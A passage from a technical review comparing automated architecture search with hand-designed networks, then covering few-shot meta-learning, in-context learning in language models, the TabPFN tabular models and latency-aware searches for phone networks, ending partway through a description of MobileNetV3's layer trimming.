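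Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested the recurrent cell that Zoph and Le's search had found for Penn Treebank. They gave every architecture the same number of weights and tuned its learning rate, dropout and other settings with Bayesian optimization until the results stopped improving. These are the test perplexities with 24 million weights:

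| Cell | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, best of three depths | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| LSTM, one layer | 59.5 | 65.9 |
| Searched cell, one layer | 59.7 | 69.8 |
| Recurrent highway network (hand-designed) | 62.2 | 75.6 |

Melis and colleagues treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable. The two one-layer cells therefore tied on Penn Treebank, the dataset used for the search, and the LSTM did better on the other dataset. The searched cell may have overfitted to Penn Treebank, but the researchers note that they would need to test it at other depths to be sure.

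The searched cell had scored 64.0 in the original paper, so retuning improved it by about four points. An LSTM of similar size from 2016 had scored 69.0, more than ten points worse than the retuned LSTM. The searched cell originally led largely because it was compared with older cells that had not been tuned as well. An automatic tuner removed that lead, so in this case automated tuning improved results more than automated architecture search did.

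### EfficientNet and compound scaling

Searched networks have their best case in image classification. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, searched for a small base network and then enlarged it with a fixed rule. The search space came from earlier work on phone networks and used a hand-designed block, the mobile inverted bottleneck. The search maximized

$$\mathrm{ACC}(m)\times\left(\frac{\mathrm{FLOPS}(m)}{T}\right)^{-0.07}$$

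where $\mathrm{ACC}(m)$ is the accuracy of network $m$, $\mathrm{FLOPS}(m)$ is its computation per image, and $T$ is a target of 400 million multiply-adds. A network with twice the target computation has its score multiplied by $2^{-0.07}$, or about 0.95. To tie with a network that meets the target and gets 77% right, it would need an accuracy of almost 81%.

The winner, EfficientNet-B0, scored 77.1% on ImageNet with 0.39 billion multiply-adds. ResNet-50, the usual hand-designed baseline, scored 76.0% with 4.1 billion.

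One can enlarge a network by adding layers, widening them or feeding in larger images. Compound scaling does all three together, using a single number $\phi$:

$$\text{depth}=\alpha^{\phi},\quad \text{width}=\beta^{\phi},\quad \text{resolution}=\gamma^{\phi},\qquad \alpha\beta^2\gamma^2\approx 2$$

Computation grows in proportion to depth but with the square of width and resolution, so raising $\phi$ by 1 roughly doubles it. A small grid search on B0 gave $\alpha=1.2$, $\beta=1.1$ and $\gamma=1.15$. With $\phi=2$, the network becomes 1.44 times as deep and 1.21 times as wide, takes images 1.32 times as large on each side, and needs about 3.7 times as much computation.

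Tan and Le tested the rule by enlarging B0 in four ways, each to 1.8 or 1.9 billion multiply-adds. Increasing only depth, width or resolution gave about 79% accuracy, while increasing all three gave 81.1%. The rule also helped ResNet-50, which reached 78.8% with it and 78.1% with added depth alone.

The largest EfficientNet, B7, scored 84.3% with 66 million weights, equalling the record held by an enlarged AmoebaNet with 557 million. The medium B4 scored 82.9%, slightly more than the hand-designed SENet, while using a tenth of the computation. But the search found only B0, and people supplied the scaling rule. Tan and Le also credit part of the gains to training settings customized for EfficientNet, which the older networks in their comparison did not have.

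### Older networks with newer training

Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, trained ResNet-200, an old hand-designed architecture, in nearly the same way as EfficientNet. Changes to training alone raised its score from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small changes to the architecture, both common since 2018, raised it to 83.4%.

The training changes depended on one another, so someone who tried them one at a time could easily have rejected several. Going from 90 to 350 epochs at first lowered accuracy by half a point, because the network overfitted. The longer training helped only with added regularization, such as label smoothing, which keeps the network from assigning too much probability to one answer. Reducing the weight decay after that produced the largest single gain, 1.5 points.

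The researchers then rescaled the network into a family called ResNet-RS. One member matched EfficientNet-B6:

| | ResNet-RS-350 | EfficientNet-B6 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Weights | 164 million | 43 million |
| Operations per image (a multiply-add counts as two) | 69 billion | 38 billion |
| Training step on TPUs, 1,024 images | 1.1 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| Training memory per TPU core | 7.3 GB | 16.6 GB |

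The ResNet does almost twice as much arithmetic in about a third of the time. EfficientNet's blocks do little arithmetic for each number they fetch from memory, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. The search had minimized the number of operations, which is a poor guide to speed on such hardware. The comparison slightly understates B6's accuracy, which Bello and colleagues estimate would rise by 0.1 to 0.3 points with newer augmentation. B7 was still slightly more accurate than the largest ResNet-RS in the comparison (84.7% against 84.4%), but took nearly three times as long to train.

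Other teams got similar results in different ways. In *ResNet strikes back* (2021), Ross Wightman, Hugo Touvron and Hervé Jégou kept the ResNet-50 architecture and improved only its training, which raised its accuracy to 80.4% with the same computation per image. In 2022, Zhuang Liu and colleagues at Facebook built ConvNeXt by modernizing ResNet-50 one step at a time. New training raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. A series of design changes, many borrowed from image Transformers, then raised it to 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for a leading image Transformer that used the same computation. These design changes, all made by people, added more accuracy than the new training did.

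RegNet, which Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues at Facebook published in 2020, falls between search and hand design. They trained 500 random networks at a time for ten epochs each, looked for what the good ones had in common, and narrowed the range of designs by hand. They arrived at a simple rule that width grows steadily with depth. With comparable training and computation, RegNets beat EfficientNets at all but the smaller sizes and ran up to five times as fast on GPUs. Bello and colleagues point out that nobody had yet tested RegNet with the strongest training methods.

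### Changes to the Transformer

Most proposed changes to the Transformer also fail when someone else tries them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) reimplemented dozens of changes in one codebase. They started from a Transformer with 223 million weights and kept either the number of weights or the computation roughly constant. They trained each model on a large body of web text and then on three language tasks, and trained separate copies on English-to-German translation.

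Most changes made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mainly small, such as a different activation function or normalization, or they added weights or slowed the model down. Several other helpful changes had originated in the same codebase. The Evolved Transformer was one of several redesigned architectures that generally did poorly. Its published lead had been half a BLEU point, measured at a smaller size and in different code.

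One objection is that Narang and colleagues used the same hyperparameters throughout, which may have suited the original Transformer best. To test this, they tried 25 other configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly. Only two improved on its first result, and neither matched the original Transformer. The team also asked the inventors of 12 changes to check the new code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct.

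The best architecture also depends on the size of the model, as Yi Tay and colleagues found when they compared ten families of architecture at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion weights. A search that can test only small models may therefore choose an architecture that is not the best at the size people want to use.

A later search by a team that again included So and Le is the main counterexample. It built Transformers from lower-level operations and produced Primer, which its developers said could match a 1.9-billion-weight Transformer with a third of the training computation. According to *Primer* (2021), most of the gain came from two changes. One added small convolutions inside the attention layers. The other, which helped most, replaced the activation function ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, with its square:

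$$\max(0,x)^2$$

This is easy to copy into another model. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it along with 18 other changes, in models with 1.2 billion weights and identical training. They measured average accuracy on 12 language tasks and used three runs of the unmodified model to estimate how much results vary by chance. With 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{19}$, or about 62%, so they applied a stricter threshold.

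By that standard two changes helped, five hurt and 12 had no clear effect. One of the two that helped then failed to train at three billion weights with any of three seeds. The squared ReLU gained 0.5 points at the smaller size, which wasn't significant after the correction, and 0.9 points at the larger size, in a single run. Both gains are in the direction that Primer's developers reported, and the baseline already used a strong hand-designed activation function. But the gains don't confirm a large saving, and the experiment did not include Primer's convolutions.

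Zhao and colleagues also found that replacing part of the attention calculation with a sigmoid function raised validation loss by only 2.4% but reduced task accuracy by 16 percentage points. A search that scored candidates on loss alone could easily have kept that change.

### Why hand design kept up

Unequal training explains much of the difference between searched and hand-designed architectures. Better training accounted for about three quarters of the ResNet-200 improvement, and better tuning reversed the ranking of the LSTM and the searched cell. Architecture still matters, as ConvNeXt shows, but differences between good architectures often have less effect than differences in training. Bello and colleagues add that training tricks can be specific to one task, so a real architectural gain may transfer better to other tasks.

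Proxy tasks also gave misleading results in both manual design and automated search. When Bello and colleagues trained ResNets for ten epochs, widening them worked best, but after 350 epochs, deepening them worked much better. EfficientNet's rule for scaling up networks came from a grid search on a small one, and training EfficientNets on smaller images than the rule prescribed gave a better balance of speed and accuracy. Zhao's results suggest that small tests can still be useful for rough filtering. All seven promising changes that trained successfully at three billion weights beat the baseline there, although their ranking changed.

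Search spaces also limit what a search can find. The spaces researchers used for image classifiers and recurrent cells consisted of variations on convolutions and gated cells, so no search of them could have found the Transformer, which people designed and published in 2017. The Evolved Transformer search later started from it. White and colleagues describe a space for language models that varies the number of layers, the widths and the number of attention heads in a GPT-style model. Broader spaces don't automatically solve this, since the 2017 evolutionary search that started from single-layer networks stalled at a lower accuracy than hand-designed networks in its space.

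The comparison also favors hand design in one respect. Hand design is itself a search by thousands of researchers, and its well-known networks are the ones that succeeded. Narang's and Zhao's results show how many of its other candidates fail.

Simple designs also have practical advantages. Chips and their software handle large, regular matrix multiplications efficiently, so a plain network can run faster than one that needs less arithmetic. Bello and colleagues argue that a simpler architecture may outperform a complicated improvement because people can scale it up faster.

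Finally, more training data raised accuracy by more than most architectural changes did. By early 2021, the best ImageNet results using extra images were between 88% and 90%, several points above B7. The networks that reached this range included a searched one (an enlarged EfficientNet, at 88.4%) and two hand-designed ones (an image Transformer at 88.6% and a convolutional network at 89.2%). Larger datasets also increase the compute needed to train each candidate. The blog post *Rethink the Future of AutoML* argues that this makes it almost impossible to apply existing search methods to large language models, and that the differences between architectures have become small.

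### Tight limits on speed and memory

The case for search is stronger when a network must fit a particular device. White and colleagues claim that search has beaten the best human designs on many tasks, but NASNet and the Evolved Transformer, which they cite, had leads that were small or did not last. They also point to networks with strict limits on memory or response time, and to less-studied datasets. Results for small networks support the case for search. EfficientNet-B0 used about a tenth of ResNet-50's computation, and the smallest EfficientNets stayed ahead of RegNet even when both were trained comparably.

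One reason for this is that small networks train quickly, so a search can test candidates at full size. It can also measure their speed on the device itself and work through many small trade-offs that a person would find tedious.

Language models face similar limits, because attention over long texts takes a lot of memory and time. In 2025 Nvidia researchers presented Jet-Nemotron, a hybrid model with full attention in a few layers and a more efficient kind in the others. They started from a trained model and searched for the layers where full attention mattered most. In their tests, a version with two billion weights was about as accurate as leading models of similar size, or more accurate, and generated text up to 53.6 times as fast. The models were trained differently, so differences in accuracy can't be attributed to architecture alone. The speed advantage comes largely from the more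 efficient attention, which people designed, while the search helped the researchers choose where to use it.

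## Few-shot meta-learning, pretraining and in-context learning

Architecture search changes a network's structure but keeps the usual training method. Few-shot meta-learning changes the training so that a network can learn a new task from a few examples, as Thrun's methods did with a single photograph of a shoe. Researchers published many such methods after 2016 and tested them mostly on images. As with architecture search, a much simpler baseline did far better once someone ran it properly.

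### The few-shot test

In an N-way K-shot test, the learner gets K labelled examples of each of N classes that it never saw in training, and must sort new examples into those classes. Image researchers usually use five classes with one or five examples each, so random guessing gets 20% accuracy. The labelled examples are called the support set, the examples to sort are called queries, and together they form an episode. A method's score is its average accuracy over several hundred episodes or more.

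Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, created the most common benchmark, miniImageNet, which has 100 classes of 600 small colour photographs. Later work mostly uses 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. Vinyals and colleagues also argued that training should look like the test, so they trained in episodes:

1. Pick a few training classes at random.
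2. Draw a support set and some queries from those classes.
3. Predict the queries' labels from the support set.
4. Change the network's weights to reduce the error on the queries.

The classes change with every episode, so to do well a network has to learn to use the support set rather than memorise which label goes with which kind of object.

### Comparing new images with labelled ones

Matching Networks classify a query by comparing it with every labelled image. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The prediction for a query $\hat{x}$ is a weighted average of the support labels $y_i$, with the labels written as lists of ones and zeros:

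$$\hat{y}=\sum_{i} a(\hat{x},x_i)\,y_i,\qquad a(\hat{x},x_i)=\frac{e^{c(\hat{x},x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{c(\hat{x},x_j)}}$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, which ranges from −1 to 1. The network does not change when it is given new classes. On miniImageNet, the best version scored 46.6% with one image per class, compared with 38.4% for the best version of an ordinary classifier adapted to the new classes.

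Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, averaged the embeddings of each class's support images into one prototype, $\mathbf{c}_k$, and compared queries with the prototypes:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert f(x)-\mathbf{c}_k\rVert^2\right)}{\sum_{k'}\exp\left(-\lVert f(x)-\mathbf{c}_{k'}\rVert^2\right)}$$

Suppose there are two classes and each embedding has two numbers. Class A has support images at (1, 0) and (3, 0), so its prototype is (2, 0), and class B's prototype is (0, 2). A query at (1, 0.5) has a squared distance of 1.25 from A's prototype and 3.25 from B's. Its probability of belonging to A is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%.

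Expanding the square shows that this is a linear classifier:

$$-\lVert f(x)-\mathbf{c}_k\rVert^2=-\lVert f(x)\rVert^2+2\,\mathbf{c}_k\cdot f(x)-\lVert\mathbf{c}_k\rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels, and the rest is linear in the embedding $f(x)$. Any nonlinearity in the class boundaries therefore comes from the embedding. Prototypical Networks reached 49.4% accuracy on miniImageNet with one image per class and 68.2% with five.

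Small choices had large effects on few-shot accuracy. A cosine can't exceed 1, so with five classes and one image of each, the original Matching Network formula can never give a class more than about 65% probability, even for a perfect match. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) multiplied the cosines by a constant and got one-shot accuracy of 48.1%, compared with the published 43.6%. Snell's team had trained Prototypical Networks on episodes with 30 classes, although the test used five. Chen and colleagues got 47.7% that way but only 44.4% when they trained with five classes, so the older Matching Networks scored higher under equal conditions.

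### MAML and its two-level update

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, kept ordinary gradient descent as the learning procedure and searched for starting weights that suit it. Their method, MAML, has an inner update for each task $i$ and an outer update across tasks:

$$\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$$
$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_i\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i')$$

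The inner update adapts the starting weights $\theta$ to one task using its support set. The outer update measures the adapted weights' loss on that task's queries and changes $\theta$ to reduce it. MAML therefore does not optimize how well the starting weights perform before adaptation.

An example with a single weight shows how this differs from training on all the tasks together. Suppose one task has the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0, and a second has the loss $2(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1 and four times as curved. Joint training minimizes the sum of the two losses. Its slope, $\theta+4(\theta-1)$, is zero at $\theta=0.8$, close to the second task's optimum.

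With an inner step size of 0.2, one step removes 20% of the distance to the flat task's optimum and 80% of the distance to the steep one's. The total loss after the step is

$$0.32\,\theta^2+0.08\,(\theta-1)^2$$

which is lowest at $\theta=0.2$. One step nearly solves the steep task from anywhere nearby, so MAML starts close to the optimum of the flat one.

| Method | Starting weight | Total loss before the step | Total loss after the step |
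|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.208 |
| First-order MAML | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.100 |
| MAML | 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.064 |

If both tasks had the same curvature, one step would remove the same share of the distance in each, and joint training and MAML would pick the same starting weight. MAML's advantage also shrinks with more steps. After 20 steps, only about 1% of the distance in the flat task is left, whatever the starting weight. In this simple setting, MAML should help when tasks differ in how quickly gradient descent solves them and there is time for only a few steps.

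The middle row of the table is a shortcut. By the chain rule, a task's contribution to the outer gradient is

$$\mathcal{L}_i'(\theta_i')\,\big(1-\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_i''(\theta)\big)$$

and calculating second derivatives takes extra computation. First-order MAML leaves out the bracket. In the example that moves the answer from 0.2 to 0.5, but on miniImageNet it hardly mattered. With one image per class, full MAML scored 48.7% and the first-order version 48.1%. Finn and colleagues suggest that second derivatives are close to zero in networks of this kind.

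Another test of MAML used sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own height and horizontal shift, and the network had to predict the curve from as few as five points. After one gradient step, MAML's network could predict parts of the curve where it had no points. A network pretrained on all the waves together could not adapt properly, because the same input called for different outputs in different tasks. MAML also adapted faster than pretraining when simulated robots had to run at different speeds or in different directions. In those tests, pretraining was sometimes worse than starting from random weights.

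These training tasks conflict because a robot can't run forwards and backwards at once, so no single set of outputs is right for all of them. Image classes don't conflict in this way, because a photograph of a dog shows a dog in every episode.

### The pretraining baselines

The ordinary alternative for images is to train one classifier on all the training classes at once, remove its last layer, keep the rest fixed as an embedding, and fit a new last layer to the support set. The better of two simple baselines in Finn's table scored 51.0% on miniImageNet with five images per class, 12 points below MAML. Chen and colleagues found that earlier researchers had trained this kind of baseline without data augmentation. With augmentation, it scored 62.5%, compared with 62.7% for Chen's own run of MAML.

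They then trained four meta-learning methods and two baselines under common conditions. One of the baselines, Baseline++, replaces the last layer with a cosine similarity comparison. The last column shows results from a harder test, in which a deeper network trained on miniImageNet and then classified bird species.

| Method | One image per class | Five images per class | Birds, five images per class |
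|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.1% | 62.5% | 65.6% |
| Baseline++ | 48.2% | 66.4% | 62.0% |
| Matching Networks | 48.1% | 63.5% | 53.1% |
| Prototypical Networks | 44.4% | 64.2% | 62.0% |
| MAML | 46.5% | 62.7% | 51.3% |
| Relation Networks (learned comparison) | 49.3% | 66.6% | 57.7% |

The plain baseline did worst with one image per class and best when the new classes were least like the old ones. Part of its lead on birds came from training its new layer for 100 steps, while MAML took only a few. MAML improved a lot when Chen and colleagues gave it 100 steps too, but this weakens the case for MAML, which was meant to make a few steps enough.

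Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019), in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, fine-tuned the whole pretrained network on the support set. With five images per class, this matched or beat the published methods on all four benchmarks, but with one image it fell behind on three. They then added a second loss term that made the network's predictions on the unlabelled queries more confident (transductive fine-tuning). With one image per class, this version led on all four benchmarks. It had an advantage over most of the other methods because it used the unlabelled queries during fine-tuning. But it took 20.8 seconds per episode, compared with 0.07 for Prototypical Networks.

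Their paper also shows that some published gains mean little. Its one-shot figure of 65.7% has a confidence interval of ±0.68 points over 1,000 episodes, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points between single episodes. A new method can therefore be reliably better on average without making a noticeable difference to someone with one small task. The number of classes in pretraining mattered more. After pretraining on 7,491 classes from the largest version of ImageNet, the network scored 87.2% on new five-way one-shot tasks without fine-tuning and 89.0% with it. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the smaller benchmarks because the test classes were different.

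Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) made the cleanest comparison in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*. They kept the pretrained network fixed and fitted an ordinary logistic regression to its embeddings. MetaOptNet, the strongest earlier method with the same network, meta-learns an embedding for another kind of linear classifier. In self-distillation, a fresh copy of the network learns to imitate the output probabilities of the first.

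| Method, miniImageNet | Network | One image per class | Five images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | four layers | 48.7% | 63.1% |
| Prototypical Networks | four layers | 49.4% | 68.2% |
| Pretraining and logistic regression | four layers | 55.3% | 71.6% |
| MetaOptNet | ResNet-12 | 62.6% | 78.6% |
| Pretraining and logistic regression | ResNet-12 | 62.0% | 79.6% |
| The same with self-distillation | ResNet-12 | 64.8% | 82.1% |

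With the larger network, the simple method tied with MetaOptNet and took a clear lead only when it added self-distillation, which MetaOptNet did not use. On tieredImageNet, a larger benchmark whose test classes differ more from the training classes, the simple method beat MetaOptNet by almost four points with one image per class, even without self-distillation. Pretraining without labels gave embeddings nearly as good as pretraining with them.

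Tian and colleagues attribute the result to the structure of the benchmarks. The classes never overlap or conflict, so one can merge the small tasks into a single 64-way classification problem. This problem is harder and forces the network to learn finer distinctions. When they trained a separate output for each class, one-shot accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.5%. They add that their result does not negate meta-learning in general, and MAML may still be better in areas such as reinforcement learning, where tasks can conflict, as they did with Finn's robots.

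### What MAML had learned

If a fixed embedding does so well, MAML may have been learning one too. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019), Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues tested whether MAML's inner steps substantially change the whole network for each task (rapid learning) or do little beyond adjusting the last layer, because the starting weights already compute useful features (feature reuse). They froze layers during adaptation and compared the network's internal representations before and after it. Both tests strongly favoured feature reuse.

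ANIL is a simplified version of MAML in which only the last layer adapts to a new task. It performed about as well as MAML on few-shot image benchmarks. MAML's elaborate training had mostly produced a good embedding, which ordinary pretraining produces more simply. This result may not hold when new tasks are very different from the training tasks. *Meta-ticket* (2022) cites BOIL, a method that adapts the embedding and freezes the last layer. BOIL beat both MAML and ANIL when the test images came from a different dataset.

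*Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a harder benchmark that comb
ines ten collections of images, including aircraft, fungi, traffic signs and handwritten characters, and varies the number of classes and examples from task to task. Tian and colleagues pretrained on its ImageNet part alone and averaged 68.0% accuracy over the ten collections. The best earlier results, chosen separately for each collection from seven methods and three network designs, averaged 60.9%, and the simple method did worse than them only on aircraft.

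In *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023), Brando Miranda and colleagues dispute the claim that pretraining always wins. They argue that a fair comparison needs the same network and optimizer for both methods, training until both stop improving, and a measure of the size of the difference as well as its statistical significance. They found that pretraining did better on average when the tasks in a benchmark had low diversity, and that MAML did better when diversity was high, though they call that difference marginal. This fits the one-weight example, where MAML helps only if the tasks differ. But they mainly tested MAML, not the wider set of meta-learning methods. Their results count against the claim that pretraining always wins, but give little reason to prefer MAML for images.

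Researchers kept developing few-shot methods after these comparisons. *Meta-Baseline* (2020) pretrains an ordinary classifier, then trains it further in episodes. The classifier in *IPEC* (2026) still builds on Prototypical Networks.

### Learning from examples in the input

In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, trained to predict the next piece of text. When its input contained a few examples of a task followed by a new case, it could often complete the new case correctly with no change to its weights. On a set of trivia questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. On one test of word meanings, it did no better than chance even with examples.

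Brown and colleagues described this as meta-learning, with pretraining as the outer loop. The inner loop, which they called in-context learning, takes place inside the model as it reads the examples. Hochreiter's recurrent network had worked the same way in 2001, but he built his sequences out of small learning tasks, while GPT-3's developers used ordinary text and one general objective.

Shivam Garg and colleagues (2022) used Hochreiter's set-up with a Transformer. On new linear functions of 20 variables, its predictions were nearly as accurate as those of least squares, the best standard method for that problem. It also learned small decision trees and two-layer networks from examples in its input. This shows that a Transformer's fixed weights can hold a good learning procedure, but the team had trained the network for exactly this purpose.

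Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) asked why ordinary training would produce in-context learning. They trained small Transformers on sequences of labelled handwritten characters and varied the statistics of the data. In-context learning appeared when there were very many classes and when characters came in bursts, several times in one sequence and then rarely again. With a few evenly spread classes, the networks stored the labels in their weights instead. Natural text has the properties that helped. A surname, for example, may occur ten times on one page and never in the next thousand. In effect, text supplies the changing tasks that Vinyals and colleagues had to construct by hand. Recurrent networks of similar size did not develop in-context learning on the same data, so the architecture matters as well.

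### Whether the model runs gradient descent inside

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that a language model reading examples carries out a hidden form of gradient descent. The mathematical point is simple if one leaves out attention's softmax. A gradient step on a linear layer with weights $W_0$ adds a sum of products of error signals $e_i$ and inputs $x_i$. Applied to a new input $q$, the updated layer gives

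$$\Big(W_0+\sum_i e_i x_i^{\top}\Big)q=W_0q+\sum_i e_i\,(x_i\cdot q)$$

The last sum has the form of attention. It adds up the values stored for earlier inputs, each weighted by how similar that input is to the new one.

For example, suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to predict the output for 3. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, starting from a weight of 0 with a step size of 0.2, gives a weight of $0.2\times(1\times2+2\times4)=2$, which predicts 6. Attention can make the same prediction without changing any weight. It stores 0.2 times each output, multiplies each stored value by the similarity between its input and 3 (here, their product), and adds the results to get $0.4\times3+0.8\times6=6$.

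Dai and colleagues also compared in-context learning with actual fine-tuning on real tasks and found that the two behaved similarly in several respects. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) challenged this line of work in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They objected that experiments supporting the theory had trained models explicitly to learn from examples, as Garg's team did, whereas language models acquire this ability from training on text. They also argued that the weights theorists constructed by hand have properties that real models' weights lack. When they tested LLaMa-7B, a language model trained on natural text, changing the order of the examples affected in-context learning and gradient descent differently, and the two also changed the model's output probabilities in different ways.

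The algebra shows only that attention can imitate a gradient step. The tests on LLaMa-7B are better evidence on whether a trained model does so. *From Words to Numbers* (2024), a paper on language models fitting numerical functions from examples, describes this as still under debate.

Another view is that the examples mostly help the model identify the task. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) derived bounds on the number of examples needed and concluded that, in their setting, in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. Sewon Min and colleagues had found supporting evidence in 2022, when replacing the labels in the examples with random ones often reduced performance only slightly. But later work found that larger models can follow labels that contradict the usual meaning of the words, which requires using the labels in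 the examples. A model may identify a familiar task or learn a new one from the examples, depending on its size and on whether the task resembles something in its training data.

### Where explicit meta-learning survives

Pretrained embeddings for images and in-context learning for language largely replaced explicit few-shot methods. Language models still achieve what Schmidhuber, the Bengios and Hochreiter sought from learning to learn, because they pick up new tasks from a few examples by a procedure that nobody wrote. But people chose the architecture, the training text and the objective, and none of the tuning or search methods described so far found that combination.

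Explicit training on many small tasks remains useful for tables of data. A column might hold blood pressures in one table and house prices in another, so one can't merge the tables into a single classification problem as Tian and colleagues did with photographs. In 2022 Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller, Katharina Eggensperger and Frank Hutter presented TabPFN, a Transformer trained entirely on synthetic tables. Training repeats four steps:

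1. Draw a random set of cause-and-effect relations between variables.
2. Generate rows of data from it and pick one column as the label.
3. Hide the label in some of the rows.
4. Have the network predict the hidden labels from the complete rows, and adjust its weights to reduce the error.

The user gives the trained TabPFN network a real table in which only the training rows have labels. The network predicts the missing labels in one forward pass, without further training or hyperparameter tuning.

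The objective resembles that of Matching Networks, and it has a statistical interpretation. If $D$ is the set of labelled rows, the lowest average loss belongs to the network that outputs

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\phi)\,p(\phi\mid D)\,d\phi$$

where $\phi$ is a possible way of generating the data. The ideal network thus weighs every explanation by how likely it is after seeing $D$. Suppose the label copies column A in 80% of synthetic tables and column B in the rest. If the two columns agree in every labelled row, the rows can't tell these explanations apart. For a new row with A = 1 and B = 0, the best prediction is an 80% chance of a 1. One labelled row in which the columns disagree would settle it.

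The first version handled up to 1,000 training rows and 100 numerical columns. A second version, published in *Nature* in January 2025, was trained on about 130 million synthetic tables and was meant for up to 10,000 rows. Its developers reported that it did better on classification in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods tuned for four hours. This result covers only small tables, and leaderboards for tabular methods provide a more independent test.

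*TabPFN-2.5* appeared in November 2025, *TabPFN-3* in May 2026 and *TabPFN-3.5* in September 2026. By then there were rival models, such as TabICLv2 and Google's TabFM. *TabPFN-2.5* lists many outside applications, including early detection of long COVID, stroke diagnosis and predicting levels of an antibiotic in patients' blood. Researchers have also used TabPFN as the surrogate model in Bayesian optimization, so a meta-learned network now helps tune other models.

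*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (October 2026) reports mixed results for TabPFN-3 on medical tables. On a diabetes dataset, TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 and the better of two boosted-tree programs, which combine many small decision trees, scored 0.828, but the gap was smaller than the reported variation. On two datasets of intensive-care patients, TabPFN-3 scored lower than boosted trees by a clearer margin, 0.792 to 0.819 and 0.759 to 0.792. A version with half the layers scored about the same as the full network on all eight datasets in the comparison, so much of the network's depth seems unnecessary for tables like these.

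TabPFN's performance also depends on how closely its synthetic tables resemble real ones, as the no-free-lunch theorems would suggest. People no longer choose and tune a model for each new table, but they wrote the program that generates the synthetic tables, so their assumptions about what data look like affect every prediction the network makes.

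## Which searched designs were adopted

A few searched designs have reached phones, standard software libraries and released language models. In most of these cases, the search adjusted an existing human design to make it run faster on a particular chip.

### Searching for speed on a phone

NASNet-A and AmoebaNet-A set accuracy records, but their small versions ran slowly on phones. *MnasNet* (2018), by researchers at Google, compares their latency (the time to process one image) with that of hand-designed networks on the processor of a Pixel 1 phone.

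| Network | Design | ImageNet accuracy | Multiply-adds | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | by hand | 70.6% | 575 million | 113 ms |
| MobileNetV2 | by hand | 72.0% | 300 million | 75 ms |
| MobileNetV2, widened | by hand | 74.7% | 585 million | 143 ms |
| NASNet-A | searched for accuracy | 74.0% | 564 million | 183 ms |
| AmoebaNet-A | searched for accuracy | 74.5% | 555 million | 190 ms |
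| MnasNet-A1 | searched for accuracy and latency | 75.2% | 312 million | 78 ms |

NASNet-A does about as much arithmetic as MobileNetV1 but takes 62% longer, so counting operations would have missed the problem. The MnasNet search therefore ran every candidate on real phones and rewarded

$$\mathrm{ACC}(m)\times\left(\frac{\mathrm{LAT}(m)}{T}\right)^{w}$$

which has the same form as EfficientNet's later objective, with the measured latency $\mathrm{LAT}(m)$ in place of operations. The researchers had noticed that doubling the latency usually raises accuracy by about 5% in relative terms. They wanted two such networks to get the same reward, so they solved $1.05\times2^{w}=1$, which gives $w\approx-0.07$. A network that takes 150 ms therefore needs 75.6% accuracy to tie with one that takes 75 ms and reaches 72%.

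The search trained about 8,000 candidates for five epochs each on ImageNet, which took 4.5 days on 64 TPUs. People had built the search space around MobileNetV2. Each block could have one layer more or fewer than MobileNetV2's, and each layer could be 25% wider or narrower. The space also included squeeze-and-excitation, a hand-designed module that strengthens some of a layer's outputs and weakens others. Without that module, the search still found a model with 74.5% accuracy and 77 ms latency, 2.5 points more accurate than MobileNetV2.

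### MobileNetV3 and MobileNetV4

In 2019 Andrew Howard and colleagues at Google combined search with hand design. According to *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019), repeating the search for a large phone network gave similar results, so they started from MnasNet-A1. For a small network they ran a new search with the latency exponent $w=-0.15$, because accuracy rises faster with latency in small networks. With this setting, a candidate twice as slow has to be 11% more accurate to score the same, for example 66.6% instead of 60%.

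A second program, NetAdapt, then trimmed the layers. At each step it

1. generates many small cuts, each of which reduces latency by at least 1% of the starting network's,
2. trains each trimmed network briefly, and
3. keeps the cut with the best ratio of accuracy change to latency saved.

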